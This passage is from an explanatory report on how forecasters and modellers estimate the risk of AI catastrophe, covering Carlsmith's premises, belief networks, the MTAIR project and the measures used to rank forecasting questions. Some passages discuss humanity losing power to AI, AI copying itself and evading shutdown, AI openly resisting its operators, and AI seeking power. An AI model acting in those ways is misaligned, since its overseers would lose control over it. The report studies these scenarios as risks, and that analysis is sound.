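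Soares made a fuller case for his side in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), where he put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes at over 90%. He listed many things that need to go right in the world, in alignment research, and inside the first organizations to build AGI. He conceded that these aren't independent, because a society that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well. Listing more problems therefore can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He doubted that he was wrong, citing the US government's response to COVID-19.

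A reader noticed that the list omits the premise that a rogue AI would defeat humanity, which Soares's argument treats as practically certain. This is close to Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, where he and Soares differ most. On the six-step version, disempowerment accounts for 33% of the gap between them, slightly more than alignment difficulty does. So anyone who decides which side must satisfy a list of conditions is also partly deciding, without argument, what happens if a misaligned system gets loose and nobody has prepared for it.

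The invented optimist in the dialogue also accuses pessimists of the multiple-stage fallacy. The pessimist says that perhaps two dozen things will change once AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that humans can't get all of them right on the first try. The optimist answers that a similar argument would wrongly have shown that nobody could build an image generator, which has to get hands, birds, colors and composition right all at once. Engineers didn't have to get lucky on each one separately, because one general learning method handled them all. But the comparison helps the optimist only if alignment is similar. Developers of image generators could fix a bad hand after seeing it, while the pessimist is describing AI that is too powerful to correct.

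### Whether the inputs deserve any trust

Thorstad's estimate is low mainly because he assigned probabilities of 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. He wanted a clearer account of what counts as planning and a positive argument for instrumental convergence, which the prediction of power-seeking depends on. He also doubted that humanity's loss of power would be permanent.

Carlsmith shared some of this skepticism. He felt that his scenario was a very specific prediction about the future, and that such predictions usually turn out wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

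One reader found Thorstad's total laughable and suggested he practice calibration, which means learning to give probabilities that match how often one is right. Another replied that extremely low probabilities aren't wrong in principle, since anyone comparing millions of possible outcomes has to give most of them tiny ones. That is right, but it's a better defense of a low total than of 0.1% for a single disputed premise. If Thorstad thought there was even a 5% chance that Carlsmith's figure of 40% was right, his own figure for alignment difficulty should be at least 2%. The same reasoning would put disempowerment at 2% or more. Those changes would multiply his total by 80, but only to about 0.002%. So he could be badly overconfident about both premises and still have good reason to think the risk is far smaller than Carlsmith thinks.

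### What a single number hides

A different complaint is that multiplying single best guesses hides how much the risk could vary. Suppose Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty is really an average of two equally likely cases. In one, alignment is easy and the right figure is 10%. In the other, it is hard and the right figure is 70%. Suppose the 40% for disempowerment is an average of 10% and 70% too, depending on how well governments respond to accidents. If all the other figures stay the same, there are four equally likely combinations:

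| | Governments respond well | Governments respond badly |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Alignment is hard | 2.2% | 15.7% |

The overall chance of catastrophe, averaged across the four cases, is still about 5%. But the risk is 2.2% or less in three of the cases and almost 16% in the other. A person who says "5%" may therefore believe that humanity is probably fairly safe but might be in serious trouble. Two people who give the same total could also disagree about how much they would learn from finding out which case we are in.

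The average stays the same only if the two uncertainties are independent. If hard alignment always came with a bad government response, perhaps because the failures would be too subtle for officials to notice, only the 0.3% and 15.7% cases would remain. The average would rise to 8%, even though each premise would still average 40%.

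## Building a belief network of the whole debate

A belief network, also called a Bayesian network, is a diagram of uncertain events whose arrows carry conditional probabilities. It can include several routes to the same catastrophe, whereas a premise chain follows only one. It can also show that two uncertainties are connected.

Each event is a node. An arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first, and the first is called a "parent" of the second. Every node has a conditional probability table, which gives the event's probability for each combination of its parents' outcomes.

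### A network with four events

Suppose an AI catastrophe happens only if both alignment and society's response fail. Society responds better after a visible warning, such as an AI system that openly resists its operators but does little damage. Warnings are more common when alignment has failed, though false alarms are possible.

| Event | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | None | 30% |
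| Visible warning | Alignment | 80% if alignment fails, 20% if not |
| Response fails | Warning | 20% after a warning, 70% without one |
| Catastrophe | Alignment and response | 100% if both fail, otherwise 0% |

Alignment fails in 30% of cases. In 80% of those there is a warning, and the response fails 20% of the time. In the other 20% there is no warning, and the response fails 70% of the time. The chance of catastrophe is therefore:

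0.3 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

Multiplying the overall probabilities of the two failures gives a different answer. The overall chance of a warning is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%, so the overall chance that the response fails is 0.38 × 0.2 + 0.62 × 0.7, or 51%. Multiplying that by the 30% chance that alignment fails gives about 15%. This figure is too high because about four fifths of the failed responses happen when alignment has succeeded, so they do no harm.

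A careful person could also get 9% from a premise chain, because the second step should be the chance that the response fails if alignment has failed, which is 30%. But they would have to work out that 30% in their head. If someone else put it at 50%, the chain wouldn't show whether they expected fewer warnings or worse responses.

You can also use the network to compare the effect of seeing a warning with the effect of making warnings more reliable. Seeing a warning raises the chance that alignment has failed from 30% to 63%, and the chance of catastrophe from 9% to about 13%, even though people respond much better after a warning. If a government requires tests that always expose failed alignment, the 80% in the table becomes 100%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 9% to 6%. A network that also includes decisions, such as whether to require the tests, and values, such as how bad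 each outcome would be, is called an influence diagram.

Leaving out an arrow also means making an assumption. Here, no arrow leads from alignment to the response, which amounts to assuming that people handle a real failure and a false alarm equally well. Someone who rejects this assumption can add the arrow, but must then estimate four probabilities for the response instead of two.

### The MTAIR project

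In July 2021 a team led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander began publishing a much larger version of Cottier and Shah's diagram. Their project, Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), aimed to turn the diagram into a model that could calculate probabilities.

The team divided the debate into modules, each with its own diagram. In the summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the first module covers analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, such as what human evolution suggests about AI. Others cover the possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, how quickly its abilities will grow, whether training will produce systems that pursue goals of their own, and whether safety research could prevent or correct such problems. The final module covers the ways things could go wrong. In some scenarios an AI system or coalition gains a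 decisive advantage over everyone else, and in others people gradually lose control without anyone seizing it.

Cruxes are nodes in the network, such as whether high-level machine intelligence will behave like an agent. The answer affects whether it will try to modify itself or design its successors, which affects the chance of a very fast takeoff and then of catastrophe. Once the network has numbers, two people who disagree about agency can each enter their own probability and see how much the estimated chance of catastrophe changes.

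The team cautioned that an arrow in their model means that information about one node is relevant to another, not necessarily that one causes the other. People could therefore use a finished version to judge how worried to be after a warning, but not to predict the effect of a policy unless the arrows involved were causal.

The team planned to ask experts for probabilities, let users substitute their own, and run many simulations with values drawn at random from these estimates. They didn't get far. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the eighth post in their series, explains that they first had to make sure experts were answering the same question. For example, researchers disagree about what a "mesa-optimizer" is (roughly, a trained system that is itself searching for ways to reach some goal), so if they give different probabilities that one will emerge, they may be talking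 about different things. People who aren't already worried about mesa-optimizers may not be able to answer at all, which would bias the results.

The team's solution was to have people sort cards labeled with AI safety terms into groups, add any missing terms, and explain their choices. When the team described this method, they had tested it only among themselves and hadn't found a way to summarize the results other than a long discussion. The 2022 report still described the software as an initial version that could take probabilities, so MTAIR seems to have produced a detailed map of cruxes without expert estimates to go with it.

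### The 2023 model

In 2023, members of the project built a smaller model that they could fill with numbers. They used Analytica, a program for influence diagrams, and started with Carlsmith's six premises and reviewers' estimates of their probabilities. Users can enter their own six probabilities and compare the result with each reviewer's.

Because the reviewers disagreed so much, the model also includes uncertainty about each premise's probability, using a curve that shows how likely an expert is to give any particular value. To get this curve, the builders converted the reviewers' probabilities to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and fitted a normal distribution. The software then draws a value for each premise, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. About half of the resulting products are below 1%, and about a tenth are above 15%.

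The software draws each premise separately, so these totals don't represent real experts. One total might combine Kokotajlo's worries about alignment with Thorstad's confidence that people would stay in control. But reviewers who were pessimistic about one of these premises were usually pessimistic about the other, so the true spread of opinion is probably wider than the model's.

In the second layer, when the builders made each of Carlsmith's estimates more uncertain, the median estimate of total risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%. The average barely changed, because a few very dangerous cases made up for the many safe ones. A writer using the name Froolow had earlier found the same drop in the median and taken it as a reason to lower estimates of the risk. But someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe should care about the average, so being unsure of the premises isn't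 a reason to worry less.

Users can also add broader evidence, such as how often past predictions of transformative technologies or the end of the world have been right, and choose how much weight to give it relative to Carlsmith's premises. At a workshop on the model, a group of research fellows suggested equal weights. The choice of weights could easily affect the result more than any single premise, and nobody has a good way to make it.

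The fellows also disputed the premises:

- Like Levinstein, the fellows thought an AI might gain power without first causing a trillion dollars of damage, for example through persuasion. It was also unclear whether money spent on defense counts toward the trillion.
- Alignment could be hard and some developers could still succeed. Their systems might help defend against the others, so anyone estimating the later premises has to imagine worlds with and without such help. The fellows suggested splitting the premise into the chance that someone builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one.
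- "Advanced capabilities" was too vague, and they would have preferred specific skills such as hacking or spreading propaganda.
- Rapid change might lead to catastrophe without any AI system seeking power.

The fellows also thought that people forecast AGI better than they forecast the systems in Carlsmith's premises. A reader disagreed, arguing that AI will never match the exact range of human abilities and can be dangerous without doing so.

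The builders hoped a shared model would help opponents argue more productively. Their best evidence came from a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After 22 organizations had been deadlocked for years, a model helped 20 of them agree on a plan, which became California law. This is encouraging, but those organizations had a specific decision to make and platforms that engineers could inspect, while people who disagree about AI catastrophe have much less to check their numbers against.

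### Extracting networks from text

Large networks take a lot of work to build and maintain. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to get language models to do it. The thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* estimates that each model in the MTAIR style took 200 to 400 hours of expert time. It also points out that such models start to go out of date immediately, and that updating one means rebuilding most of it. (The chapter credits the MTAIR team with structured interviews to collect probabilities, but the team's own posts describe expert elicitation only as a plan.)

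Meyer's system works in two stages. First, a language model reads a text and lists the events and the arrows between them. Second, the software turns every gap in the probability tables into a question, and the language model answers it, using the author's figures where there are any and its own estimates where there aren't. Carlsmith's report produced more than 100 questions. The finished network therefore mixes Carlsmith's opinions with the language model's guesses.

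Meyer didn't measure how accurate the system is. The chapter *AMTAIR* mentions accuracy of 70% to 80%, but only as a level that might make the system useful. It describes a small comparison in which two people separately built networks from a paper on how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. Each took four to six hours, while the system took less than two minutes. The two people agreed closely on the events and arrows, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. A reasonable reader could take the paper's warning that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" to mean anything from 40% to 70%, and if the author had no number in mind, no method can extract the right one.

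The system also made mistakes where the author did give numbers. In the network it extracted from Carlsmith's report, the chance of catastrophe is 5%. But the same network has a 20.8% chance that humanity loses power and a 95% chance of catastrophe if it does, which together imply about 20%. The 20.8% is the product of Carlsmith's first three premises, so the system apparently left out the next two. The 5% matches Carlsmith's own figure, so checking only that number would not reveal the error.

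Tests on other subjects also suggest that language models need supervision. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) counted missing, extra and reversed arrows when models reconstructed standard textbook networks. The best prompting method averaged less than one error on each of two small networks, but about 42 on a larger one. These networks may also have been in the models' training data. In a thesis on detecting cyberattacks, *Unterstützung des Modellierungsprozesses von Bayes’schen Netzwerken durch Large Language Models*, models were right up to 78% of the time when judging how one event affects another.

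Language models can still help fill in the probability tables. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) found that combining the models' estimates with data improved results even when there was plenty of data. But for AI catastrophe, there are no past cases to correct the estimates against.

### Too many numbers

A table doubles in size with each yes-or-no parent added, so an event with three such parents needs eight probabilities and one with ten needs 1,024. Builders can sometimes replace a table with a rule, as in the four-event example, where catastrophe happens if and only if both failures do. But such a rule is a strong claim that often nobody believes exactly.

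Another solution is a tree of scenarios that can't happen together. *We made a map of the Doom Debate* describes one from a 2026 project at AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research program. Each scenario has a probability and a chance of doom if it happens. The four-event network becomes a tree with three branches: a 24% chance that alignment fails with a warning, a 6% chance that it fails without one, and a 70% chance that it succeeds. Multiplying the first two by their chances of doom, 20% and 70%, and adding the results gives 9% again. A tree like this is easy to fill in, but only if everyone accepts the same list of scenarios.

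Researchers who need detailed networks have started to use simulated experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) required thousands of estimates, so it used a language model to answer as several imaginary security specialists. One human expert then reviewed the estimates for implausible values. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes ways to check this approach, such as testing whether the estimates change in the right direction when the attackers or the defenses improve.

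Participants at a workshop covered in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that experts are scarce and expensive, and few know both AI and the relevant kind of risk. The participants were encouraged that simulated experts' estimates correlate strongly with those of real experts, but estimates that were all twice as high as the real ones would correlate perfectly. Simulated experts are even less helpful for finding cruxes, because the aim is to learn why particular people disagree.

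A long calculation can also make guesses look like measurements. In Meyer's example, requiring developers to certify an AI system as safe before deploying it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 5% to about 1.2%, and Meyer suggests that an analyst could report a reduction of "75%±15%". But the main input is a guess, loosely based on regulation in other fields, that certification would be 80% to 90% effective. In the chapter *Discussion*, Meyer defends using numbers because people who say "highly likely" are already relying on rough probabilities, and others can at least see and change them in a model. This is a good reason to write the guesses down, but it doesn't justify reporting the result so precisely.

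Feedback is also hard to represent in a network, because the arrows can't form a loop. A warning might lead to regulation, which might slow AI development and make later warnings less likely. To include this, a builder would need separate nodes for each period, which would require even more tables.

### People who divide up the world differently

Two people can fill in the same network with the same numbers and still disagree because they think with different "primitives", the basic concepts they use to understand a subject. In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, Hickman, a forecaster at the prediction platform Metaculus, imagines Arjun, who thinks in terms of how competent institutions are in general, and Bernice, who judges a government's effectiveness separately in each crisis.

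Suppose a catastrophe requires a government to mishandle two crises, an AI cyberattack and then an accident at an AI laboratory. Arjun and Bernice each give both failures a 50% chance. Bernice thinks the two are unrelated, so she puts the chance of both at 25%. Arjun thinks there is a 50% chance that the government is competent, in which case it will fail each test 10% of the time. If it is incompetent, it will fail each one 90% of the time. For him the chance of two failures is:

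0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 41%

If the network has a node for each crisis and no arrow between them, both people will enter 50% twice and get 25%. They will seem to agree, because the network has nowhere for Arjun to put his main belief. If someone adds a node for general competence, Bernice will have to give probabilities for a concept she doesn't think is useful.

Hickman suggests that people build their own trees of questions and then forecast on each other's. Bernice could fill in Arjun's tree by giving the same chance of failure whether or not the government is competent, which would show him exactly where they disagree. This takes more time than giving everyone the same form, and it doesn't produce a single network of the whole debate. Separate trees are probably still better for finding cruxes, since a single network mostly reflects how its builders see the subject.

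### Reporting belief and plausibility

The MTAIR team considered several ways to represent experts' confidence in their own estimates, and planned to use ranges of probabilities for simplicity. They also considered Dempster-Shafer theory, which Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has since recommended for AI risk.

An expert divides 100% among evidence that a catastrophe will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance, rather than giving one probability. "Belief" is the share for catastrophe, and "plausibility" is that share plus ignorance. For the die with one star, two blanks and three unseen faces, the belief that it will land on a star is one in six, and the plausibility is four in six.

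To get a probability from these figures, Lohn divides the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence on both sides. Two people can then have the same belief in catastrophe and give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250:

| | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

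These two people would gain little from arguing about the case for catastrophe, because they disagree about how strong the case against it is and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim that real skeptics and concerned people differ in this way, and he thinks the two groups in the 2023 study probably did differ in belief. He had not seen anyone apply the method to AI risk.

The method is less helpful when an analyst has to combine several opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's weight represents ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%, because each has some evidence for it and neither has any against it. If the rest represents evidence against catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2, or 3%, and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%. The remaining 29% is conflict. Dempster's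 rule discards the conflict and rescales the other figures, so belief in catastrophe and its plausibility are both 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 32%.

Lohn accepts as a serious weakness that different rules can give such different answers and that no rule is always best. An analyst who didn't ask what the experts meant by 15% and 20% could report a combined belief anywhere from 3% to 32%.

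## Finding the questions that would change minds most

A large belief network contains more questions than anyone has time to investigate. To choose among them, the Forecasting Research Institute scores each question by its value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to change their credence in the ultimate question.

### Value of information

The calculation starts from the log score, a common way of scoring forecasts. It is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. If you give an event 20% and it happens, you score log 0.2, or −0.70 (all logarithms here are base 10). If it doesn't happen, you score log 0.8, or −0.10. Scores closer to zero are better.

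Suppose you have been saying *p* when the right probability is *q*. Switching to *q* would improve your expected score by:

gain(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. VOI is the average gain from the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is:

VOI = P(C) × gain(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × gain(P(U if not C), P(U))

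Take Alice, the forecaster whom Rosenberg and colleagues invented. Her 20% credence in catastrophe would become 28% if AI copies itself and avoids shutdown by 2030, which she thinks 35% likely, and 15.7% if it doesn't. By the formula, a "yes" would gain her 0.00797 and a "no" 0.00267, so:

VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.00453

You can get the same number by measuring how uncertain Alice is before and after the answer. The usual measure is entropy, which is zero for a credence of 0% or 100% and highest at 50%:

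entropy(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Alice's 20% forecast has an entropy of 0.2173. A "yes" would raise the entropy to 0.2575 and a "no" would lower it to 0.1887. Weighted by the probabilities of those answers, 35% and 65%, the average is 0.2128, so the answer should reduce her uncertainty by 0.0045 on average. Information theorists call this reduction the mutual information of the two questions, and it equals VOI for anyone whose forecasts obey the averaging rule.

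A "yes" would move Alice from 20% to 28%, which is closer to 50%, so she would be less certain than she is now. She would still want to know the answer, because 28% would then be the better forecast.

Many questions have no value to a given person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the data from its 2023 study, includes a skeptic with the alias Eve. She gave a 15% chance that AI would be behind many of the costliest cyberattacks before 2030 and that a breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. Her credence in catastrophe was 3% and would stay there if this happened, so the question's value of information (VOI) for her is zero.

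### Percent of maximum

A VOI of 0.0045 means little by itself. The best possible question for Alice would be one that told her for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. It would remove all of her uncertainty, so its VOI is her entropy, 0.2173. Percent of maximum (POM) compares a question with this ideal:

POM = VOI / entropy(P(U)) = 0.00453 / 0.2173 = 2.08%

The question about AI avoiding shutdown would remove about a fiftieth of Alice's uncertainty. Even the concerned group's best questions in 2023 had median scores close to that.

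Dividing by the maximum matters most when people start from very different credences. The maximum VOI is 0.244 for someone at 25% and only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, so the same VOI could be trivial for the first person and large for the second. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms partly because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Logarithms alone don't rank the changes that way, because the gain from the 15% to 18% change is still about nine times as big. The 0.1% to 0.2% change ranks higher only when each gain is divided by its maximum, which gives 4.9% for that change and 0.8% for the other.

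### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much its answer is expected to narrow the gap between them. To measure the gap, Rosenberg and colleagues add what each person would gain by adopting the other's credence if the other is right:

gap(a, b) = gain(a, b) + gain(b, a)

VOD is the current gap between two people's views minus the expected gap after they learn the answer. They may disagree about how likely each answer is, so the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds.

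The imaginary pair from the start of this report, whom we'll call Lena and Omar, disagree only about how likely explosive economic growth is by 2030.

| | Lena | Omar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 40% | 0.710 |
| If explosive growth happens | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| If it doesn't | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.005 |

Lena gives such growth a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, and Omar gives it 44%, or 11 to 14. The geometric mean of these odds corresponds to a probability of 8.2%, so the expected remaining gap is 0.918 × 0.005, or just under 0.005. The VOD is about 0.705, which is 99.3% of the original gap. Lena and Omar will agree either way, because Lena will be badly surprised if the growth happens and Omar will drop nearly all of his worry if it doesn't.

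Rosenberg and colleagues call a question like this, with a positive VOD, a convergent crux, and a question with a negative VOD a divergent crux. Forecasts from two concerned participants in their study, Vincent and Stella (both aliases), show how a VOD can be negative. The question was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in some year before 2070.

| | Vincent | Stella | Gap |
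|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such growth | 35% | 52% | |
| Catastrophe, overall | 30% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Catastrophe, if growth happens | 60% | 1% | 1.28 |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 13.9% | 19.8% | 0.01 |

Vincent thought such growth would mean that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, while Stella thought it would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI. The compromise probability of growth is 43%, which makes the expected gap 0.56, nearly five times the present gap. The question is therefore very informative to both of them but a bad choice for settling their disagreement.

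### How far a skeptic can expect to move

The averaging rule, which stops someone at 0.1% from expecting more than a one-in-ten chance of reaching 1%, keeps VOI low for any skeptic. If a person's credence is *p*, any chance of later reaching *q* or more adds at least that chance times *q* to the average, so:

chance of reaching q ≤ p / q

The limit covers every moment up to 2100, because even if someone at 0.1% stopped updating the first time they reached 1%, their final estimate would still have to average 0.1%. In a more extreme example from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), someone who puts the risk at one in a million can expect at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever reaching 0.1%.

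The same reasoning limits the effect of a single event. If a skeptic with a credence of 0.1% thinks an event is 20% likely, seeing it happen can't raise their credence above 0.5%. A skeptic who says the event would raise their credence to 5% has to lower the 20% or raise the 0.1%.

One skeptic in the 2023 study noticed a conflict of this kind. The skeptic had put the risk at 0.000001% but thought there was perhaps an even chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upward. A forecast is already too low if half of possible futures would raise it and the rest would leave it unchanged. The skeptic multiplied the forecast by ten, and later by ten again, the second time "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

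People who are concerned about AI risk can lower their estimates much further. Someone who puts the risk at 25% can coherently see a 70% chance that their estimate will fall almost to zero, as long as it would otherwise rise above 80%.

POM is a fairer way than VOI to compare the two sides. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% sees a one-in-ten chance that the answer to a question will raise this to 1%, and expects it to fall to zero otherwise. One in ten is the highest chance of reaching 1% that someone at 0.1% can consistently expect. The VOI is only 0.0010, less than a quarter of Alice's, but the POM is 29%, about 14 times hers.

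Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each side expects the other to learn. They kept the skeptics' updates but used the concerned group's probabilities for the events. On the question of whether METR will find that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown, this raised the skeptics' median VOI about 120-fold. If the concerned group is right about how likely that finding is, many skeptics should expect to change their minds more than they currently do. The two sides could therefore bet on whether METR will report it.

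### The conditional-tree interview

These measures can rank questions, but someone has to think of good ones first. McCaslin and colleagues asked experts to build conditional trees, which are small belief networks with a few yes-or-no events leading to the ultimate question. Interviewees could learn the idea in about ten minutes. Each interview took about an hour:

1. The interviewer explains the tree and offers $1,000 if one of the interviewee's ideas becomes one of the project's most valuable questions.
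2. The interviewee gives a credence in the ultimate question and describes what mainly drives the risk. They also agree on suitable dates, by default 2030, 2050 and 2070.
3. The interviewee suggests events that could happen by the earliest date, that are at least 10% likely, and that would raise their credence a lot.
4. The interviewer reads the list back. The interviewee picks the best event, or combines several with "and" or "or", and adds detail.
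5. The interviewee gives a new credence on the supposition that the event happens, and the interviewer adds it to a diagram on a shared screen.
6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 for the later dates, following one path along which the signs get steadily worse.

If someone started with a very high credence, the interviewer could ask for reassuring events instead. Question writers later turned the ideas into forecasting questions with rules for deciding the answer, because writing such questions takes time and few experts have practice at it.

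The interviewers regretted not asking how likely each event was, since VOI depends on it. Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic but unlikely events, and the interviewers suspected that they had encouraged this. Some interviewees, mostly older professors, wouldn't stick to the format, which made their ideas difficult or impossible to turn into questions.

### How the questions scored

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. The ultimate question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Thirteen of the experts put the chance above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

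Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. They were skeptics, with an average credence of 0.25%, and had all taken part in the 2023 study. They spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions and later about 20 minutes on each of a smaller set. For comparison, they also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Some of the scores were:

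| Question | Source | Average POM |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI causes over a million deaths that nobody intended, and experts see no effective response | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, from voting or from moving freely | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | Interviews | 1.59% |
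| By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
| By 2030, an AI passes the Turing test specified in a well-known bet | Platforms | 0.27% |
| By 2030, companies let AI do much of their buying | Interviews | 0.02% |
| Language models playing chess | Platforms | 0.00% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in this comparison were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. McCaslin and colleagues found that among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10).

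Platforms don't set out to collect informative questions, so it isn't surprising that they do badly on this measure. People forecast on an election because they care who wins. But the platforms also neglect some topics that worry experts. Harm caused by AI made up about 20% of the topic labels on the interview questions, compared with 7% on the platforms' AI questions. Alignment made up 20% and 12%, respectively. One team member compared the experts' 31 ideas about alignment with the platforms' existing questions and judged that only two were fully or mostly covered. The platforms had especially few questions about power-seeking AI and what developers think of alignment work.

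The nine-to-one result applies only to skeptics. Eleven concerned experts also rated questions, but their survey included just two of the popular ones. One of these, on whether AI will match human graduate students in a broad exam by 2040, came third out of 13 with a POM of 4.19%. The experts' top question was whether there will still be no AI system by 2070 that is both highly capable and apparently aligned. It scored 14.71% with them and 0.37% with the superforecasters. Questions about 2040 to 2070 scored far higher with the experts than questions about 2030 (5.9% against 0.63%). If that holds for other concerned people, the questions that would change their minds most will take decades to answer.

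Scores for single questions can't be added up because the answers may overlap, so seven of the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions. Their average credence would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four alarming events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. Several questions together could therefore change these skeptics' views substantially, although they thought the most alarming combinations unlikely.

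### Cost, and whether the interviews were necessary

The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023, and eight people helped write the questions. Experts were willing to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues suggest holding shorter interviews, with only one or two finished questions from each, and perhaps using language models or paid volunteers for some of the work.

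It's also unclear how much of the advantage came from the interviews. The team chose most of the interview questions because they had done well in an earlier round of ratings, but chose the popular ones mainly by number of users. Two interview questions that the team picked at random from those with low early ratings scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the popular questions. Someone who wrote 75 questions without interviewing anyone and kept the best might do nearly as well, though two questions are very little evidence.

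### Hasty, inconsistent and extreme ratings

For the 2030 questions, the one-minute ratings had almost no relation to the 20-minute ratings that the same superforecasters gave two months later. The correlation was 0.03. In the quick round, every rater gave the question about deep learning revenue a score of zero, and it then came second among the 2030 questions. News and changes in wording may explain some of this. The ratings for later dates looked much more stable, with a correlation of 0.99, but for the lower-scoring questions it was only 0.1 to 0.4. (If the quick ratings were this unreliable, filtering by them can't have helped the 2030 questions much, which is a point in favor of the interviews.)

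Ten minutes may not be enough either. The 2023 study included nearly the same question about METR twice, and the skeptics' median POM was 0.05% when they had about ten minutes and 0.90% when they had about an hour.

One person's answers can also contradict each other. Suppose someone puts catastrophe at 1%, gives an event a 10% chance, and says catastrophe would be 50% likely if the event happened. The last two numbers imply at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. McCaslin and colleagues found that their forecasters often made this mistake at first, so the survey software asked them to revise. After similar requests in the 2023 study, only six of 647 sets of forecasts were still inconsistent. Consistent answers may still be poorly considered, because people can pass the check by adjusting whichever number is easiest to change, and some careless answers will be consistent by luck.

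With so few raters, one person can determine which question ranks highest. The 3.55% for the question about AI keeping people from their money or from voting came mostly from a single superforecaster, for whom it scored 25%. This person thought the event 0.5% likely but would have raised their credence in extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so this scenario accounted for half of the extinction risk they saw. Without this rating, the question's average would be about 0.5%. The interview questions for 2030 would still score higher, but by a ratio of between six and seven to one instead of the roughly ten to one calculated from the published averages.

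The top question, about a million deaths, also ranked first because of one person's strong opinion. The team had originally dropped it after ranking the questions by median score, which one extreme rating barely affects. McCaslin and colleagues defend using averages because an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. But the superforecaster who gave the 25% had given 1.8% on the same question two months earlier, so even if such a faction exists, its view may not be stable.

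The experts' ratings have the same weakness. Their forecasts implied that extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI kept many people from their money or from voting than if it didn't. A reader questioned this because such an event might also frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question. It added that the concerned group in 2023, which included many of the same people, expected deadly AI accidents to lower the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

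Larger samples would help, and in August 2024 Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* opened the ultimate question and four of the most informative ones to the public, along with conditional forecasts linking them. McCaslin and colleagues suspected that these complicated questions would be less fun to forecast, and so might attract fewer people than the popular questions, which had scored lower.

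## Wording a question so that its answer bears on the crux

Forecasters can only rate a question as written, and it may differ a lot from the claim an expert had in mind. Proxy validity is how far the answer to a question settles the claim that the question operationalizes. A clear question can still have low proxy validity.

### Turning "AI systems will seek power" into a question

Several of Carlsmith's premises depend on the claim that AI systems will seek power. That claim is a crux for at least some people, but nobody can settle it as it stands. To turn it into a question that can be settled, a writer has to choose an event, a threshold, a date and a judge, and decide how to handle borderline cases.

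"Seek power" could refer to what AI systems want, what they can do, or what they actually do. Nobody can directly observe what they want, and a system that could seize resources might never try. The question should therefore be about an action, such as an AI taking control of money or computers without permission.

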